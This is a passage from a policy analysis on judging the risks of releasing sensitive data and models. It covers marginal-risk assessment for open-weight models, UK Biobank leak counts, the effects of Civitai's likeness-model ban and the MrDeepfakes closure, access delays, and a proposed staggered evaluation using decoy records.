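| Ease of new defences | Hard once people have the weights | A ban could cover every model an insurer might use |
| Uncertainty | How much the model has memorised | How accurate it is on callers |

The hospitals cannot argue that the facts in their patients' notes are already on the web, as a company releasing a general chatbot often can about the facts its model repeats. Nearly all the disclosure risk is therefore marginal, meaning that the release itself adds it.

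Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier analyses of misuse against their steps for assessing risk and found six incomplete. The six may still be right, but none of them alone shows that open models increase the risk to society. In preliminary assessments, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for non-consensual sexual images. The judgement about software flaws dates from February 2024, and language models have since learned to find and exploit such flaws without human help. An assessment of marginal risk therefore needs a date and regular revision.

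Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI tested them against open models that people could already download, including DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). But according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare open models with such baselines.

When applying the framework to sensitive data, the hospitals should compare the two options they are choosing between, a download and a query service, and count the leaks that the query service would allow. They should also consider releases by other groups. If ten hospital groups each post a model that can detect depression, the last nine can each truthfully say they added little to what an insurer could already do. No group would then have a reason to hold back, even though insurers might gain a better tool with each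 release.

Marginal risk is also a poor measure of misuse of consent. If a marketing company trains on recordings that patients gave for seizure research, it wrongs those patients even if it could have learned the same thing from other people's recordings. Kapoor and colleagues also say that their framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it does not weigh the risk against the benefits or account for the downsides of withholding the model.

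### Why incident counts mislead

UK Biobank's takedown notices to GitHub named 170 developers. More than 22,000 researchers have used UK Biobank's data, which suggests a simple calculation:

170 ÷ 22,000 = 0.8%

This figure is not the share of researchers who leak data, because some of the 170 were probably never approved users and had copied the files from somebody else. UK Biobank also seems to have used formal notices mainly when it could not identify the person behind an account, so the figure would leave out approved researchers who deleted their files after an email. medConfidential (2026) says that UK Biobank privately admits to more than 500 further instances. If each of those involved a different approved researcher, the rate would be about 3%. UK Biobank has publicly described the uploads as "a small proportion of cases" without giving a number.

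A file with a few codes also counts the same as one with the diagnoses of 400,000 people. And the count includes only leaks that somebody found, which makes comparisons between organisations unreliable. If one repository had 100 leaks a year and detected 20% of them, it would report 20. A stricter repository that had 50 leaks and detected 80% would report 40, so it would look worse despite having fewer leaks.

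Comparing gated data with open data is harder still, because an open dataset has almost no rules to break. If a wellness company trains a model on open brain recordings, nobody records an incident, but if it got the same recordings from a restricted archive by lying about its purpose, the archive would record a violation. An open dataset can therefore have no recorded violations even if its use causes harm.

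Even if the 0.8% rate were correct, judging whether UK Biobank's gate reduced harm would also require knowing how often people would have misused the data if anyone could download it.

### Before and after a secure platform

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of incident rates before and after a repository moved from downloads to a secure platform. UK Biobank's move in 2024 is an obvious case to study, but the results would be difficult to interpret. Many research groups kept their old copies, so leaks from the earlier system could continue after the change. The platform did not check exports, so researchers never worked under the full set of controls. UK Biobank also began searching harder for leaks, which would raise the number detected even if the true number fell.

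*UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science* (2026), a letter to Nature, argues that analysing data remotely would reduce breaches but could not fully prevent misuse by authorised users. Both claims are plausible given how such platforms work, but they still need to be tested empirically.

No one seems to have compared misuse of open and controlled datasets of the same kind. Brain imaging would be a good place to try. *The spectrum of data sharing policies in neuroimaging data repositories* describes repositories that hold similar scans under very different rules, from fully open sharing to signed agreements with security requirements. But only three of the eight sets of terms it compares require users to report violations, so researchers would have to look for misuse themselves, using the same method for every repository, instead of relying on the repositories'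 records.

### Bans on models of real people

The best comparative evidence comes from image generators. A likeness model is usually a small add-on file that makes an image generator depict a particular person, and people often use them to make sexual images without that person's consent. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found nearly 35,000 downloadable likeness models, mainly on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, and 96% of the models targeted women.

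In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people, citing pressure from payment processors and new legislation (404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). Users responded by copying more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about a seventh of the likeness models Hawkins and colleagues had counted, so a large share seems not to have moved straight to another prominent website. However, the two counts may define likeness models differently, and nobody knows how many people saved copies privately.

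Some trade also continued on Civitai itself. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 paid requests posted there up to January 2025, of which 323 were for images or models of real people. Some of these were sexually explicit, which Civitai's rules already prohibited. Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn* reports that such requests and the responses to them were still available on the site after the ban. The 323 could serve as a baseline, but there is no matching count from after the ban.

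Two studies looked for displacement around the time of the ban:

| Study | What it measured | What happened | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum* | Mentions of models, guides and other resources in 282,154 comments on 4chan | A brief rise in July and August 2025 | The data start on June 9, after the ban |
| Wang and colleagues | Dates on which harmful image models appeared on eight websites | A surge on the archive CivArchive on April 24, 2025 | This followed an earlier change to Civitai's rules, not the likeness ban |

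The surge that Wang and colleagues found came one day after Civitai tightened its general safety rules. The number of new harmful models on Civitai fell only from 451 in April to 446 in May. But the researchers collected their data up to May 2026, so models that Civitai had removed by then may be missing from its totals. A surge on a single day could also mean a few archivists copied files in bulk, rather than thousands of developers moving to a new site.

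Medeiros and colleagues quote a user who complained that people now had to make private models of celebrities, and that he could not find models of two women he named. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that the ban made models harder to get. A ban that adds hours of work may stop casual users even if it does not stop committed ones, and counting surviving copies would not measure that effect.

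*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined explicit models that 4chan users linked to. Of the linked models on one archive, 63% had at some point disappeared from their original platform and were still available. Wang and colleagues' figure for CivArchive is much lower, at 12%, probably because people have most reason to link to an archive when the original is gone. Neither figure measures the share of removed models that survive.

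The same study found that open models from the Stable Diffusion family produced 42% of the fully synthetic images, and Wan, another open model, produced 67% of the videos. Closing these models would not have prevented all of this abuse, because some users would have switched to commercial "nudify" services, which can cost as little as six cents an image. These tools often need only one photograph, and 56% of the material depicted people who were not celebrities, so much of the abuse would remain possible even if every likeness model were removed.

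### The closure of MrDeepfakes

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) uses a more careful design. On April 28, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish nonconsensual deepfake pornography. A week later, MrDeepfakes, a large website for sharing it, shut down. The researchers studied what then happened on three other forums.

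They estimated how activity in each forum's deepfake section would have developed without the two events, because the forums might have been growing anyway and a before-and-after comparison would not account for that. For each forum, they took sections with other kinds of pornography and found the weighted mixture, called a synthetic control, whose weekly activity had most closely matched the deepfake section's before the events. They used the mixture's later activity as the estimate.

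| Forum section | New posts per week, compared with the estimate |
|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | 737 more |
| Website B, AI-generated | 103 more |
| Website B, fakes | 17 more (not significant) |
| Website B, celebrities | 65 fewer (not significant) |
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 more |

To test whether chance could explain the increases, the researchers treated each comparison section in turn as if it were the affected one. The increases on Website A, on 4chan and in Website B's AI-generated section stood out more than any of the effects estimated for the comparison sections. 4chan had only nine comparison sections, so even the most extreme result had a 10% probability of arising by chance.

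The study is good evidence that sharing did not collapse, but weaker evidence that the law and the closure caused the rise. Activity on Website A began to climb in mid-March, before either event, at about the time British regulators began enforcing a separate law. AI tools were also improving and spreading. A mixture of ordinary pornography sections would not reflect that trend, so growth in AI could look like displacement.

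The size of the increase supports this doubt. MrDeepfakes averaged about 134 posts a week, with 48,734 in about seven years. Website A's weekly increase alone was more than five times that average. Even if MrDeepfakes was much busier towards the end, its users moving elsewhere could hardly account for the whole increase.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also measured posts of images and requests for them, not downloads of models, so their results provide little evidence about Civitai's ban. Someone can replace a banned likeness model with a new one made from about 20 public photographs, but rebuilding the psychiatric model would require the notes. Restriction before release should therefore work better for the hospitals than bans after release have worked for image models.

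### Research that gates delay or prevent

The harm that restrictions cause is also hard to count, since a study that nobody carries out leaves few traces. Waiting times are the easiest part to measure:

| Source | Reported wait |
|---|---|
| *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* | Among 80 users of NIH's genetic database, 37.5% waited less than three months and 37.5% three to four months |
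| *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* | Two to three months on average for a simple application, up to six for a complicated one, and more than six for data from a Canadian partner |
| *The Dementias Platform UK (DPUK) Data Portal* | A median of 28 days and a mean of 40 for a committee's decision |
| *Data Access and Usage Practices Across a Cohort of Researchers* | Up to seven years for some datasets at a children's hospital |

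These figures measure different things. *UK research data resources based on primary care electronic health records* warns that published access times often cover only the wait for a committee's approval, although researchers may then wait much longer for the data. The waiting times in the first survey come only from respondents who had obtained data. An average based on completed applications would leave out the project of one researcher at the children's hospital, who wanted to compare its patients with those in the rest of the province but gave up after years of trying.

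Still, the 28-day median suggests that gated access does not have to be slow. Dementias Platform UK uses standard legal agreements and a common application process for most of its datasets. By contrast, *Standardising Access to Sensitive Data with Machine-Actionable Access Conditions* describes researchers in the Netherlands who have to satisfy several data holders, each with its own committee and fees.

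Researchers also use restricted data much less than public data. In a survey reported in *The need to redefine genomic data sharing*, 49% of respondents used public datasets at least once a week, compared with 8% for restricted ones, and 26% said they would never use restricted datasets. Part of the gap may reflect different needs, since researchers are more likely to need a public reference genome than a file of patients' diagnoses for everyday work.

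Greenbaum and colleagues made an earlier attempt to compare the two kinds of access, using an open project in which volunteers publish their own genomes and a controlled database of cancer patients. *Data Sharing in the Post-Genomic World* objects that they counted people who viewed the open project's website but only approved projects at the controlled database. Comparing these counts can mislead, because a thousand visitors may do less research than ten approved teams.

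Studies that cover only open data give some idea of how much a gate could hinder research. *The OpenNeuro resource for sharing of neuroscience data* identified 165 publications that reused the platform's open brain scans. Collecting the same data again would have taken more than 21,000 visits by participants, or about $21 million at $1,000 a scan. The loss from a gate would probably have been smaller, because some of the researchers would have applied for access and others would have studied something else. *Assessment of the impact of shared brain imaging data* found that open scans also attracted scientists from a broader range of disciplines, who may be the least likely to know how to apply.

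Piwowar and Vision (2013), in *Data reuse and the open data citation advantage*, compared 10,555 studies of gene activity and found that those with public data received 9% more citations, after allowing for many other influences. But they compared public data with data that was not publicly available, and access through a committee that approves most applicants falls between the two.

There is less evidence on who loses access and on which independent checks never happen. Researchers could start by counting how many of the approved projects on NIH's public list belong to the richest universities. But the list would not show who was unable to apply, or which checks they would have done.

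### A feasible evaluation

Repositories could answer many of these questions if they collected the same information and introduced new controls in a planned order.

Evaluators would first register every release of data or a model, with its date, its access conditions and a description of what people could already get elsewhere. Without that description, nobody can reconstruct the baseline years later. They would also log each application from first enquiry to data delivery, including refusals, abandoned applications, and the applicant's country and type of institution, so that they could measure the burdens of restricted access on applicants as well as its benefits.

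Next, they would plant traceable records. Before giving a researcher the psychiatric notes, for example, the hospitals could add a few invented patients who appear in no other copy. If those patients turned up online, the hospitals would know whose copy had leaked. They could plant invented sentences in the training data in the same way and test whether a suspect model completes them, though the test would miss a model that had memorised little. The invented patients would have to be few and ordinary so as not to distort research on rare conditions.

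Planted records can also help estimate how many leaks go undetected. Suppose an independent team puts 20 decoy files of invented patients on public websites, and the repository's usual searches find 12. The searches detect about 60% of such files, so if they also find 30 real leaks, the true number is probably around 50. This works only if the decoys are about as hard to find as real leaks, and it does not account for copies that people share privately.

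The repositories could then introduce a new control, such as checks on exports, at random times. With 12 repositories, three would start every six months:

| Half-year | Repositories with the checks | Repositories still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 12 |
| Second | 3 | 9 |
| Third | 6 | 6 |
| Fourth | 9 | 3 |
| Fifth | 12 | 0 |

Every repository would eventually get the checks, and during the middle three half-years evaluators could compare repositories that have them with repositories that do not yet have them. A general rise in data theft would affect both groups. Random order matters because repositories that volunteer to go first may already be the most careful.

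An effect on rare incidents would be hard to detect. Both columns add up to 30, so each condition would have 30 half-years of observation. If a repository without the checks has one leak per half-year on average, and the checks halve that rate, evaluators would expect 30 leaks without them and 15 with them. Leaving aside changes over time, chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable only about 2% of the time. If leaks are five times rarer, the expected numbers are six and three, and chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable about a quarter of the time. Evaluators would then need to study many more repositories or count more frequent warning signs, such as borrowed accounts and attempts to export patients' records.

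Researchers have randomised access before. In *Open access publishing, article downloads, and citations*, Davis, Lewenstein and colleagues (2008) randomly made some of 1,619 journal articles free to read and kept the rest behind a subscription. The free articles had 89% more full-text downloads. No ethics committee should let hospitals publish randomly chosen psychiatric notes, so a trial with such data could compare only stricter and looser restrictions. Repositories could randomise whether data are fully open if the owners would accept either option, as with brain scans from volunteers who had agreed to public release.

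UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* has required researchers to register their public code accounts since April 30, 2026, so the organisation could now count leaks per registered account. If it starts the decoy tests before its automated export checks begin, it can compare the periods before and after, although a comparison within UK Biobank alone cannot rule out other causes.

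Finally, repositories would publish every incident with its size, how they found it, and the number of users and copies at the time. A repository that searches thoroughly will report more leaks than one that doesn't, so repositories have a reason to search less. Funders could remove that incentive by paying an independent team to run the same searches and decoy tests at every repository.
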